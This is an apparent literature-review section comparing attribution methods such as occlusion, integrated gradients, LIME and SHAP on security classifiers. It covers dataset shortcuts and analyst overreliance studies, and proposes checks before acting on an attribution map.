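Papers often report three further properties that are easier to measure. One is agreement, which is how similar the maps from different methods are. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet a certain small set of reasonable requirements at once, and conclude that some disagreement is unavoidable.

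Attribution methods that agree may be wrong in the same way. Occlusion with zeros and integrated gradients with an all-zero reference both give zero padding a score of zero, even if the detector depends on it. This agreement comes from the shared reference, so it adds no evidence about the detector.

Stability is how little a map changes when the input changes slightly. Sakib and colleagues measure it as the average correlation between a photograph's map and its maps after added noise, blur, flipping, or small changes in brightness and contrast. The masking method that scored best on their deletion test was the least stable of the four, and a gradient method that scored worse on that test was the most stable. For files, it isn't clear what counts as a slight change, since altering one byte can turn one instruction into another. If the new byte changes what the detector's decision is based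 on, the map should change too.

An attribution map is sparse if a few parts of the input receive most of the total score. Analysts like sparse maps because there is less to read. But if a detector combines weak evidence from across a whole file, a sparse map isn't faithful, because it leaves out most of that evidence.

An attribution map that marked the first 1,024 bytes of every file would be perfectly stable and very sparse. Two tools that both produced such maps would agree completely, whichever detector they were supposed to explain.

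## How explanation methods score on security classifiers

Few of the main comparisons of explanation methods on security classifiers include occlusion, and none of those discussed below scores it on a convolutional malware detector. They test other methods on convolutional detectors, or occlusion on other kinds of network. A result for another method is evidence about occlusion only if occlusion shares the property that caused the result.

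### A convolutional detector for Android apps

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six methods on four security systems. Gradient saliency, integrated gradients and LRP are white-box methods, meaning that they need the network's internals. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA (a relative of LIME designed for security data) are black-box and need only its outputs. The comparison did not include occlusion.

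DAMD is the only CNN among the four systems. It classifies an Android app as malicious or benign from the sequence of instructions in the app's code. Warnecke and colleagues trained it on three-quarters of a set of 2,123 apps, and it classified 94.9% of the rest correctly.

Their accuracy measure is the area under a deletion curve. For DAMD, they replaced the top-ranked instructions with no-ops, which do nothing. Their sparsity measure is higher when more scores are close to zero. For stability, they ran each method three times on the same apps and averaged the share of the top 50 instructions that two runs had in common. The table gives the results for DAMD, with times measured on an ordinary processor.

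| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.499 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.69 |
| LRP | 0.504 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.013 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.858 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.011 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.833 | 0.040 | 0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.966 | 0.713 | 0.007 | 4.5 |
| LEMNA | 0.983 | 0.625 | 0.016 | 690 |

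Integrated gradients and LRP were the only methods whose top-ranked instructions had a real effect on the verdict. Two runs of LIME on the same app shared an average of two instructions out of 50.

The black-box methods probably did so badly because they had too little data. LIME and LEMNA each fitted a model to 500 altered copies of an app, but some apps have about 520,000 instructions, each with its own coefficient. LIME did much better on smaller inputs. On a system that takes 50 pieces of source code at a time, its deletion area was 0.571, against 0.574 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients led by 0.05 with 135 features, 0.13 with thousands of features, and 0.42 on DAMD. The four networks also differ in design, so input size may not fully explain the widening gap. Treating each function of an app as one part would be a fairer test of LIME.

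Occlusion is also a black-box method, but it doesn't have this problem when the fill is fixed, because it involves no randomness and repeating it produces the same map. However, overwriting each of 520,000 instructions in turn takes 520,001 runs of the network, though non-overlapping windows of 1,000 instructions would reduce this to 521. He and colleagues skipped occlusion on a network of this kind because it required too many runs.

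Warnecke and colleagues also checked whether each method could explain every input, a property they call completeness. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA need some altered copies of an input to change class, which rarely happens with benign apps. On Drebin+, a fully connected network that reads lists of app features, only 31% of benign apps had at least 5% of their altered copies classified as malicious. SHAP gave every feature of one benign app a score of zero. Occlusion can use changes in the classifier's output that are too small to change the class, but its map of a benign app may still be nearly blank, because removing parts of the app seldom makes it look malicious.

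They didn't run any attacks to test robustness. They judged it from published attacks and gave all six methods the lowest mark.

The deletion results don't include a random ranking for comparison. He et al. included one in their deletion test, and random removal again did better than some explanation methods on the Android network and the source-code detector. In one piece of vulnerable code, removing the 20% of words that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the score from 100% to 27.6%, while removing a random 20% lowered it to 11.9%. They note that malicious or vulnerable samples easily turn into normal ones when any parts are removed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports a similar problem on breast scans, where explanation methods did about as well as random masking when the masked areas were filled with a fixed brightness.

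He and colleagues' trend tests, which do not remove features, support part of the earlier ranking. On the Android network, white-box methods other than DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, did better than black-box ones. Integrated gradients did well, as did a variant that averages its squared maps over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients have therefore scored well on two quite different tests with this type of detector, and this is the best-supported result for a convolutional malware classifier in these studies.

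He and colleagues' evidence on occlusion for CNNs comes from images. Occlusion averaged 0.75 over the three trend tests on handwritten digits, against 0.82 for integrated gradients, and it stayed among the better methods on four CNN designs trained on CIFAR-10. These images are about 32 pixels wide, so a sliding window covers them quickly. It would take much longer to cover an app with half a million instructions.

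### Four studies of PDF malware

Four of the studies explain networks trained on Mimicus, a collection of PDF files described by 135 features, such as the number of fonts or JavaScript objects. These networks are fully connected, not convolutional, but they allow a comparison of explanation methods, including occlusion, on nearly the same task.

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, argued that LIME suits security data badly because it assumes that the network behaves linearly near the input and that features are independent. LEMNA fits several linear models at once:

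$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(\beta_k \cdot x + \epsilon_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=2}^{M} |\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S$$

Here *K* is the number of linear models, $\pi_k$ is the weight of the *k*-th model, $\beta_k$ is that model's coefficients for the *M* features, and $\epsilon_k$ is random noise. A small *S* forces neighbouring features to have similar coefficients, which suits sequences of bytes. For PDF files, where the order of the features means little, Guo and colleagues set *S* to 10,000, which hardly restricts the coefficients.

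The first test measured how closely each fitted model reproduced the network's output. The typical error on PDF files was 0.026 for LEMNA and 0.118 for LIME. These errors are little help in judging the explanations, because the test compared the outputs only at the file being explained. A constant equal to the network's output for that file would have zero error without explaining anything.

In the LEMNA paper's more informative tests, the top-ranked features were removed, copied into a sample of the opposite class, or kept while everything else was randomised. Copying LEMNA's top five features into a PDF of the opposite class changed its classification in 75% of cases. LEMNA beat LIME and random selection in all three tests, and LIME did no better than random selection on PDFs.

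Warnecke and colleagues found the reverse on the same type of data, with LIME beating LEMNA. The deletion areas were 0.257 for LIME and 0.405 for LEMNA (lower is better), and LIME also won on the other three systems. However, they used their own version of LEMNA, with three linear models instead of six. Guo and colleagues had found that four worked about as well as six, but the results they show are from a different task. The two groups also scored deletion differently. Guo and colleagues counted verdicts, while Warnecke and colleagues averaged the score as it fell. Running Guo and colleagues' original code on Warnecke and colleagues' test would show which difference matters. Until then, LEMNA's advantage over LIME looks unreliable, particularly since the group that found it had designed LEMNA.

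SHAP had the worst deletion area on PDFs, at 0.565, and integrated gradients the best, at 0.206. In He and colleagues' tests on PDFs, integrated gradients also did well on deletion but poorly on the trend tests, where plain gradient saliency averaged 0.66 and its smoothed variant 0.63. Kernel SHAP had a similar reversal on film reviews.

For PDF files, part of the reason may be that integrated gradients and the deletion test both overlook absent features. Each feature is one if present and zero if absent, and both methods usually compare features with zero, so a feature that is already zero has no effect on either, just like zero padding in a file. Absent features may matter a great deal here, because Warnecke and colleagues report that 98.4% of the benign PDFs contained fonts but only 20.8% of the malicious ones did. A detector could easily treat missing fonts as a sign of malware. Gradient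 saliency can give that missing feature a score, but testing it with occlusion would require setting the feature to one.

In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) tested occlusion on a PDF detector and on a recurrent network that reads system logs. The table gives some of their average scores. Faithfulness here is the correlation between a feature's score and the fall in predicted probability when that feature changes. Monotonicity measures whether the network's performance keeps improving as important features are restored. Sensitivity measures how much the attribution map changes when the input changes slightly.

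| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Monotonicity (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.777 | 0.271 | 0.183 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.746 | 0.271 | 0.262 |
| Occlusion | 0.676 | 0.276 | 0.408 |
| Gradient times input | 0.668 | 0.271 | 0.315 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.667 | 0.271 | 0.242 |
| LIME | 0.217 | 0.002 | 0.249 |
| SHAP | 0.171 | 0.012 | 0.390 |
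| Gradient saliency | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.726 |

In Bhusal and colleagues' results, occlusion came third of eight methods on faithfulness and first on monotonicity. They nevertheless gave it the lowest overall rating, below SHAP, and called its explanations poor. They also concluded that gradient-based methods consistently outperformed LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which their figures don't support for occlusion.

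That judgement seems to rest on which features occlusion picked. On PDF malware, most other methods ranked at least some well-known signs highly, such as JavaScript counts, while occlusion ranked the time zone of the file's creation date first. This makes its explanation less plausible, but it could still be accurate. Warnecke and colleagues found the time-zone feature in 99.9% of malicious PDFs and 85.5% of benign ones, so a network could have learned to use it.

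Redundancy may explain the missing JavaScript features, since the data include two closely related counts, *count_js* and *count_javascript*. It may also explain why the average, highest and lowest positions of the images in a file, the top three features for integrated gradients, don't appear in occlusion's top ten. Removing the features in each group together would take two extra runs per file.

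Occlusion's faithfulness score of 0.676 isn't independent support for it either, because single-deletion tests like this one largely repeat occlusion's own measurement. A score below 1 suggests that the map and the test differed in the fill, the output or the number of features removed at a time.

### Recurrent networks for code, logs and alerts

LEMNA's most impressive results come from a task that the later comparisons didn't repeat, finding where each function starts in machine code. An analyst needs to know this to translate the code back into readable instructions. Guo and colleagues trained four recurrent networks, one for each compiler setting, to find function starts in sequences of up to 200 bytes from 2,200 programs.

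Blanking the five bytes LEMNA ranked highest left at most 25% of sequences with their original classification. Blanking the top 25 bytes, at the lowest compiler setting, left 5.8% unchanged. Copying those 25 bytes into a sequence of the opposite class transferred the label in 93.9% of cases, and keeping them while randomising the rest preserved the label in 98.0%. The agreement between the three tests is fairly good evidence that the explanations are faithful, because copying bytes into a real sequence damages it in a different way from blanking them.

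Guo and colleagues also used the explanations to correct errors. For each misclassified sample, they created new training samples by replacing the five most misleading features with random values, then retrained the network. Errors fell for all five classifiers. With the second-highest compiler setting, missed function starts fell from 107 to 59 and false ones from 129 to 62, out of about 4.2 million bytes. Retraining on samples with five other features randomised would show how much of the improvement was due to LEMNA's choice of features.

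The source-code detector in Warnecke and colleagues' comparison is also recurrent, and LEMNA's deletion area on it was 0.764, much worse than those of LIME and integrated gradients. In trend tests by He and colleagues, integrated gradients and its smoothed variant scored highest on this type of detector, but their averages were only 0.45 and 0.30, which are small correlations by the scale used in that study. They report that black-box methods, which they take to include occlusion, generally did worse than white-box methods on sequences.

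For system logs, Bhusal and colleagues explained a network that predicts the next event from the previous ten and raises an alarm when the real event is unexpected. In one anomalous sequence, occlusion, LIME and integrated gradients scored event 10, the end of a data transfer, highest. Gradient saliency, gradient times input and DeepLIFT scored event 4, the arrival of a data block, highest. A security expert with over ten years of experience agreed with the choice of event 10 and was surprised by the choice of event 4. DeepAID, which searches for the smallest change that would make the sequence normal, identified event 9 instead.

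Occlusion agreed with the expert on logs and disagreed with accepted signs of malware on PDFs, but neither result measures faithfulness. The evaluations also used very few experts. Li and Gadyatskaya (2024) point out in *Position* that only one person judged the malware explanations.

In *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network to separate important network alerts from irrelevant ones, using 20,000 alert groups from a university in Tallinn. They compared LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and found DeepLIFT best overall on faithfulness, complexity, robustness and reliability. They didn't test occlusion, and their network wasn't convolutional.

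Kalakoti and colleagues measure reliability by comparing the top-ranked features with five that the university's analysts consider important. One of the five is the output of an existing clustering program that marks an alert group as ordinary or unusual. Kalakoti and colleagues treat the match as validating the explanations, but Jacovi and Goldberg reject this kind of check against human-made labels.

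### Images made from running programs and firmware

Researchers who turn security data into images use CNNs more often, but they score the explanations less often. Brosolo and colleagues included occlusion on malware images and compared the maps by eye. Chen, Yagemann and Downing also relied on inspection in *To believe or not to believe* (2019). They tested only LIME, on versions of VGG, a CNN first trained on photographs.

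The first network detected PDFs that attacked Adobe's Acrobat Reader. Its data were traces from a processor feature that records which instructions a program executes. A recurrent network, trained on benign traces, predicted the next block of instructions. Each correct prediction became a white pixel and each wrong one a black pixel. The images came from 1,249 benign and 1,314 malicious traces, and VGG classified the test images with 100% accuracy.

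LIME highlighted several spots in a long run of black pixels. Chen and colleagues traced these spots back to the program, which was making the same call several hundred times in a row in code that reads TIFF images. That code had a well-known vulnerability. The pattern occurred in all the malicious traces and none of the benign ones, including traces they made as a check from harmless documents with TIFF images.

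This is much better than judging whether a map looks sensible, because it shows that the highlighted region distinguishes the attack. But it doesn't show that VGG used that region. All the malicious files belonged to one family, so other parts of the picture may have separated the classes just as well. Turning the highlighted pixels white and running VGG again would have directly tested whether it relied on them.

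Chen and colleagues' second experiment used 13,394 malicious and 5,772 benign Windows programs. They made images of which system functions each program called, how often and in what order, and classification reached about 95% accuracy with each type of image. For one malicious sample, LIME highlighted functions for encryption and web traffic, which both malware and browsers use. The maps for the order of calls were hard to interpret, and the researchers suspect that the network had memorised at least one sample. If so, a confusing map might accurately reflect how the network made its decision. They use "fidelity" to mean plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation looks to a person.

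Bhusal and colleagues also used CNNs, but only for photographs and digits that an attacker had altered to cause mistakes. They explained these networks with gradient saliency and integrated gradients, not occlusion. They detected altered CIFAR-10 images with 99.6% precision and 93.5% recall by setting a threshold on how spread out the saliency scores were. Integrated gradients didn't separate altered from unaltered images well. This test measures how useful a map is for detecting attacks but doesn't establish that the map is faithful, because an unfaithful map could also pass if the alteration changed it in a regular way.

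*Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues, IFIP Networking 2026) studies firmware, the software built into devices. The paper converts the first 1,024 bytes of each of 38,887 files into a 32 by 32 image. Its convolutional network computes eight internal values, called concepts, and multiplies each by a weight that depends on the input. The products add up to the class score, so they serve as a built-in explanation.

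The network was 99.38% accurate, but always answering "benign" would have been 97.91% accurate because that share of the files was benign. Removing the most important concept lowered accuracy to 7.92%, while removing the least important one left it at 98.29%, which is good evidence that the ranking of concepts is meaningful. Keeping only the top concept gave 98.20%, which is weaker evidence because it is only slightly above the 97.91% baseline.

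They then changed every byte by up to 4 in the direction that most increased the network's error. Accuracy fell to about 10%, but the built-in explanations barely changed, with a similarity of 0.973, where 1 means identical direction. In byte-level maps, SHAP and integrated gradients changed less than the built-in explanation, and Grad-CAM was consistently unstable. They did not test occlusion.

Less change in the explanation isn't clearly better here. The attack reversed most of the verdicts, and an analyst who sees nearly the same explanation before and after gets no warning that the second verdict is wrong. Georgiades and colleagues present the stability as a diagnostic sign to use alongside other checks, and don't claim that it makes the verdicts trustworthy.

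### Disagreement between methods and between runs

In *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) examined LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two methods that produce rules, Anchor and LORE, using five collections of Android malware and 10,000 benign apps. The classifiers' inputs were lists of features such as permissions, which lack the grid structure that a CNN uses. They did not test occlusion.

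For one malicious app, LIME and LEMNA treated the permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, but SHAP treated it as evidence against. The rules from Anchor and LORE shared no features. Fan and colleagues therefore measured stability, robustness and effectiveness. Li and Gadyatskaya report that LEMNA, LORE and Anchor scored below 0.5 for stability on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two methods can disagree because they define importance differently. That can't explain a difference between two runs of the same method on the same model and file with the same settings, so at least one of those results must be an inaccurate estimate of what the method is meant to measure. It is therefore fair to require any method to be repeatable. Occlusion with a fixed fill meets this requirement, but occlusion with noise and replacement with randomly chosen donors don't.

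Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP when the network's internals are available and LIME when they aren't. They also suggest training a copy of the detector on its outputs and explaining the copy. They tried this with LRP on the two fully connected systems. On average, the copies shared about 70% of their top ten features with the original on Android apps and 55% on PDFs. Occlusion would avoid this loss because it can query the deployed detector directly, but their study has no figures for comparison.

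| Study | Model types | Best and worst methods | Was occlusion tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Recurrent and fully connected; no CNN | LEMNA best; LIME no better than random on PDFs | No |
| Chen and colleagues | CNNs on images of program activity | Only LIME, without a score | No |
| Warnecke and colleagues | One CNN, two fully connected, one recurrent | On the CNN, integrated gradients and LRP had the best deletion areas and LEMNA the worst | No |
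| Fan and colleagues | Classifiers that read lists of app features | LEMNA, LORE and Anchor had low stability | No |
| Bhusal and colleagues | Recurrent and fully connected; CNNs only for altered images | Integrated gradients best; occlusion rated worst despite good faithfulness | Yes, but not on the CNNs |
| He and colleagues | CNNs on photographs and Android apps; also fully connected and recurrent | On the Android CNN, integrated gradients and its smoothed variant did well; LIME and Kernel SHAP did worse | Yes, but not on the Android CNN |
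| Brosolo and colleagues | CNN on malware images | No ranking; compared by eye | Yes, without a score |
| Kalakoti and colleagues | Recurrent; no CNN | DeepLIFT best | No |
| Georgiades and colleagues | Self-explaining CNN on firmware images | SHAP and integrated gradients most stable; Grad-CAM least | No |

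## How attributions mislead analysts

An attribution map can mislead an analyst in three ways. The map can be wrong about what the classifier's output depends on. The map can be accurate, but the classifier may rely on a shortcut, a feature that separates the classes in the dataset but isn't what makes a sample malicious. Or the analyst can infer too much from an accurate map, for example that every unmarked part of a file is harmless.

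### One highlighted region, three explanations

In a hypothetical example, a detector flags a program because its malicious logit is 3 higher than its benign logit. Replacing 2,048 bytes in the resource section with zeros lowers this difference by 4, so the occlusion map highlights those bytes.

To test the map, the analyst replaces those bytes with resource data from ten other programs, five harmless and five malicious. If the difference falls by only about 0.2 each time, the detector isn't responding to anything specific to the original bytes, and the zeros probably caused the drop. In that case, the score correctly measures the effect of the zeros, but the map is wrong about what the verdict on the real file depends on.

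If the replacements also lower the difference by about 4, the map is right about the region. But the bytes might be an icon that a free installer builder adds to every program it makes. To test for this shortcut, the analyst can copy the icon into harmless programs. If the detector starts flagging them, it is responding to the icon, which can't do any harm.

The bytes might instead be encrypted settings that the malware reads when it starts, which would be a good reason for an alert. The analyst might still wrongly assume that deleting them would disarm the program. Running the detector again can't correct this mistake, because the mistake is about what the program does, so the analyst has to read the code that uses the settings.

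It makes sense to test the map before looking for a shortcut, since a feature the detector ignores can't be one.

Low scores can also mislead analysts. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) adds exact copies of features to three malware datasets and tests whether the model performs as well as before while SHAP credit moves from each original to its copy. An analyst who saw only the original feature's reduced score might think the property it measures had stopped mattering. Occlusion could give both the original and its copy a score of zero, as it could with any redundant pair.

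### Shortcuts behind near-perfect scores

In *Debugging Malware Classification Models Based on Event Logs with Explainable AI*, Gwak, Wakodikar and colleagues (2023) found two shortcuts in their data. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on logs of what programs did under Windows. Each feature counted one type of event. They explained the model with TreeSHAP, a fast form of SHAP for tree models.

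Gwak and colleagues' first dataset had 700 malicious programs and 699 harmless ones, and the model classified it with 100% accuracy. TreeSHAP attributed most of the model's output to file and registry events (the registry is where Windows keeps its settings). The explanations of single samples showed that every harmless program had a count of zero for all of these events. Those counts can't be right, because programs such as Word and Chrome open files constantly. The logging tool had been overwriting events before it could save them. After the researchers changed the logging and collected the harmless logs again, accuracy was 99.6%.

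The second dataset had 148 harmless and 148 malicious scripts, and accuracy was again 100%. One type of file query occurred an average of 79 times in the harmless logs and 1.5 times in the malicious ones. When the researchers ran both groups in the same environment, the averages were 4.4 and 6.4, so most of the original gap had come from differences between the machines. With logs from several environments, accuracy fell to 85%.

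The drop to 85% is strong evidence of a shortcut. The 99.6% on the first dataset is harder to trust, because the malware ran in a virtual machine with a simulated network and the harmless programs ran on ordinary computers. The paper doesn't mention moving the harmless programs when it describes the new logs, so some of the accuracy may still come from the difference in machines.

These results concern the data more than any explanation method, and they provide little evidence about occlusion. Occlusion with zeros might even have hidden the missing logs in the harmless samples, because the counts there were already zero. TreeSHAP compares each count with an average baseline, so it can assign importance to an event's absence.

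Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, found a shortcut in a convolutional network. In an earlier paper, other researchers had trained the network to recognise traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's connection, and reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Its input was the first 784 bytes of a session, arranged in a 28 by 28 grid.

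Jacobs and colleagues' tool, Trustee, trains a small decision tree to imitate a classifier. For this network, a tree using only three bytes reproduced every classification on the test data. It split the data mainly on whether byte 49 was 17 or less. In most of the VPN recordings, that byte is a protocol number, which is 6 or 17 in this dataset. The other recordings begin with an extra header containing the machines' hardware addresses. This header shifts everything after it, so byte 49 is part of an address. The tree was separating two recording formats, which are unrelated to whether the traffic used a VPN.

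To check the tree, Jacobs and colleagues altered bytes and reran the original network. They changed the tree's three bytes in the VPN sessions to imitate ordinary traffic, then altered longer ranges of bytes.

| Bytes altered | Average F1 of the network |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

If the network had followed the tree's rule, changing the three bytes would have made it misclassify every VPN session, but the change made no difference. The tree had correctly exposed a flaw in the dataset and had matched all of the network's classifications on unaltered data, but it was wrong about which bytes the network needed. The headers contain many clues to the recording format, and the network could evidently use others when these three bytes were changed.

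Single-byte occlusion would probably have given all of these bytes low scores, whereas covering the headers as a block would have exposed the problem. The results don't include a test that altered 128 bytes later in the session, so some of the final drop may come from damaging any large part of the input.

A shortcut can also look like sound expert knowledge. Jacobs and colleagues explained a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017, the dataset Klepetko used for packet grids. The forest identified Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server send back part of its memory, by the size of the largest packet the server returned, which seems sensible because the attack produces oversized replies. But when they removed this feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attack almost as well. In the recordings, the attacker never closed the connection between messages, which made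 both values unusually high. An attacker who opened a new connection for each message might not produce such high values, and an analyst who saw a map highlighting packet size would have no reason to suspect this.

In the later editorial *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) examined nine published network models with F1 scores close to 1, including the VPN classifier. They judged none of them credible and traced every problem to the training data. They chose the papers informally, looking for near-perfect results they could reproduce, so the sample can't show how common such faults are. But a near-perfect score seems a good reason to check whether the model relies on a shortcut before trusting any attribution map.

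*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) opens with two older examples of misleading results, one of which is bias "across space and time" in malware classification. A test can overstate a classifier's performance if the training files are newer than the test files, or if malware is much more common in the test than on real computers. Dates can also give the classifier a shortcut. If the malicious files in a dataset are mostly newer than the harmless ones, traces of a recent compiler will help to separate them.

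Their other example is the base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection, where even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alerts are false. Suppose a detector scans a million files a day, 100 of them malicious. If it catches all 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it raises about 1,100 alerts, of which about 1,000 are false. Software can draw an attribution map for every alert. If it scales the colours to each map's own maximum, as is common, every map will have a bright region, so a bright region is not evidence that the alert is correct.

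### The same map for an engineer and an analyst

Suppose an attack detector has the same fault as the VPN classifier, and an accurate map highlights the hardware address of one machine. An engineer who knows how the data were recorded will see that the detector has learned the recording format and collect better data. An analyst who sees the same map during an alert could easily mistake the address for a sign of attack and cut the machine off from the network. An analyst could make the same kind of mistake when a map highlights a packer's routine or an .eh_frame section in a malware image.

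Both ways of reading appear in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023), which reports interviews of about an hour each with 18 security practitioners. The interviews covered four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, highlighted history, similar examples and a confidence score. One participant imagined a security expert and a machine-learning expert using highlighted features to find faults: "your network is learning this, but it should not".

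But nine of the 18 also wanted explanations to teach them about the attack itself. One said of a highlighted characteristic, "That would build my own mental heuristic model." If the characteristic is a shortcut, the analyst will look for it in future investigations, including those that don't involve the detector.

Some participants worried that a wrong explanation could waste an analyst's time or lead the analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. Another participant was less concerned, saying that everyone they knew investigated an alert before reacting to it. These are opinions, and the study didn't measure whether explanations made anyone more accurate.

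Experts can also choose an explanation method because it agrees with them. Bhusal and colleagues showed their malware expert the feature rankings from eight methods for malicious PDFs. The expert immediately said they would use only the methods that ranked the average position of images first, which is a judgement of plausibility. The expert was also interested in *author_dot*, which SHAP ranked highly but which they had never considered a sign of malware. It may be a useful discovery or a quirk of the dataset, and an analyst can't tell which from the ranking alone.

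### What analysts look at, and when they follow the machine

*Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han et al., 2023) measured which information people use to classify malware. In an online game, 38 experts and 72 novices classified 20 programs as malicious or harmless. Each report started blank, and players used up points to reveal each type of information, so they had a reason to choose only what they needed.

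Experts got an average of 4 of the 20 programs wrong, and novices 6.3. Both groups relied mainly on the same information. Apart from antivirus results, which the researchers withheld from the models, experts looked most often at network activity, processes and changes to files, and least often at the resource section.

The researchers then trained a random forest and a CNN on 21,944 reports. The forest classified 17 of the 20 programs correctly and the CNN 16, about as well as an average expert. SHAP ranked the resource section as most important for both models. The models did worse than random guessing when they had only the information that experts had chosen.

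An analyst may reject an accurate map because it highlights the resource section, which analysts seldom check, or may trust the map and focus on resources while overlooking the network traffic. Aonzo and colleagues found that malware often hides programs or large blocks of data among its resources, which would make the resource section a reasonable feature for a classifier to use. But all the harmless training files came from one computer with software from one package collection, and the malware came from elsewhere, so some of the section's importance could reflect that difference. The players saw no explanations, so we can't tell from the game how a map would have changed their decisions.

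About half of the experts made more mistakes than the number of answers they said they were unsure about, which is also a reason for caution about self-assessment.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft trial of its own product, provides the clearest measurement of overreliance. Bono randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups to sort suspicious emails. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts with a short written justification, and a control group worked without them. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono introduced mistakes by reversing some verdicts and supplying justifications that fitted the reversed verdicts.

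| Agent's verdict | Analysts' errors with the agent | Analysts' errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly "malicious" | 12% | 18% |
| Correctly "not malicious" | 14% | 35% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Wrongly "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |

The agent greatly reduced false alarms when it correctly cleared an email, but when it wrongly cleared one, analysts missed the threat almost three times as often as the control group did. The differences for "malicious" verdicts were small enough to be due to chance.

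The analysts had some reason to follow the agent. Bono had told them that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and they earned one point for recognising a harmless email and four for a malicious one. With no other information, they would average 0.95 points by agreeing with such a verdict and 0.20 by disagreeing. But they could also examine the emails, and the control group caught 83% of the same threats that way.

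The trial can't show how much of the effect came from the justifications, because the analysts saw them together with the verdicts. The order of the emails could also have contributed, since analysts with the agent saw the wrongly cleared email after all those marked malicious, while the control group saw the emails in random order. A third group saw the emails in the agent's order without its verdicts. Comparing the threats missed by that group with those missed by analysts with the agent would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts and justifications.

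*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining simulated alerts. The 24 participants, 12 analysts and 12 graduate students, each handled four alerts with each style of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 |
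| Confidence display with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 |

The "what would change" style is the closest to occlusion. An analyst might read, for example, that the alert would have a lower priority if the sender's address weren't on a list of known threats. This style did significantly better than a written reason or a confidence display alone, but it took the most time and participants found it the most demanding. Novices tended to trust written reasons too much.

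The study had no condition without an explanation, so it can compare explanation styles but can't show that any of them helped. Rajhans also reports higher "trust calibration" for the last two styles, but this was based on a questionnaire about trust. Measuring calibration would require comparing each person's trust with how often the recommendations were right.

A third experiment used attribution scores from SHAP rather than occlusion. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that selects relevant information about a network alert and shows SHAP evidence for and against each type of attack, without recommending an answer. Thirteen people who weren't security analysts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately with it and took 24% less time. The experiment tested the whole assistant, so the selection of information may have helped more than the SHAP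 scores.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how such signals affect analysts' decisions. No published experiment seems to have tested occlusion maps on working analysts. A useful experiment would include alerts the detector gets wrong and alerts it gets right because of a shortcut. It would compare three groups of analysts: those who see only the verdict, those who also see an occlusion map, and those who also see a map of randomly chosen regions. If the random maps raised accuracy or confidence as much as the occlusion maps did, the gain wouldn't come from what the occlusion maps show.

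### Checks before acting on a map

An analyst can test an attribution map without access to the detector's internals. The last two checks in the table don't require running the detector again.

| Check | Warning sign | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Change the fill | The highlighted region loses its high rank | The map misreports the model |
| Occlude several regions together | Regions with low scores cause a large drop together | The map misreports the model by hiding redundant evidence |
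| Compare with random regions of equal size | They lower the score about as much | The map misreports the model |
| Look for the highlighted feature in harmless samples | It is common there, or comes from the way the data were collected | The model uses a shortcut |
| Examine the code or process itself | The highlighted part does nothing harmful, or the harmful part lies elsewhere | The analyst infers too much |

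Changing the fill works best with content from several donors, some of them malicious.

Regions occluded together should share a function or a likely source of evidence, such as all the fields of a packet header or all the copies of one program. If occluding them together causes a large drop in the score, the analyst can split the group in half and test each half. The analyst also needs to occlude an equally large group of regions from elsewhere in the input as a control, because removing more of a file does more damage regardless of what the removed regions contain.

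The comparison with random regions needs a different fill or region shape from the one used to make the map. Otherwise, the top-ranked window will automatically rank first. For a file, the random regions should come from the same section as the highlighted region where possible. With 20 random regions, a highlighted region that mattered no more than the others would still rank first about once in 21 tries.

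Software could run these tests before an alert reaches the analyst. Trying five donors on the highlighted region and on 20 random ones takes 105 runs of the classifier, far fewer than the 961 needed for the byte-image map. The analyst would then see the map with a note on whether the highlighted region passed.

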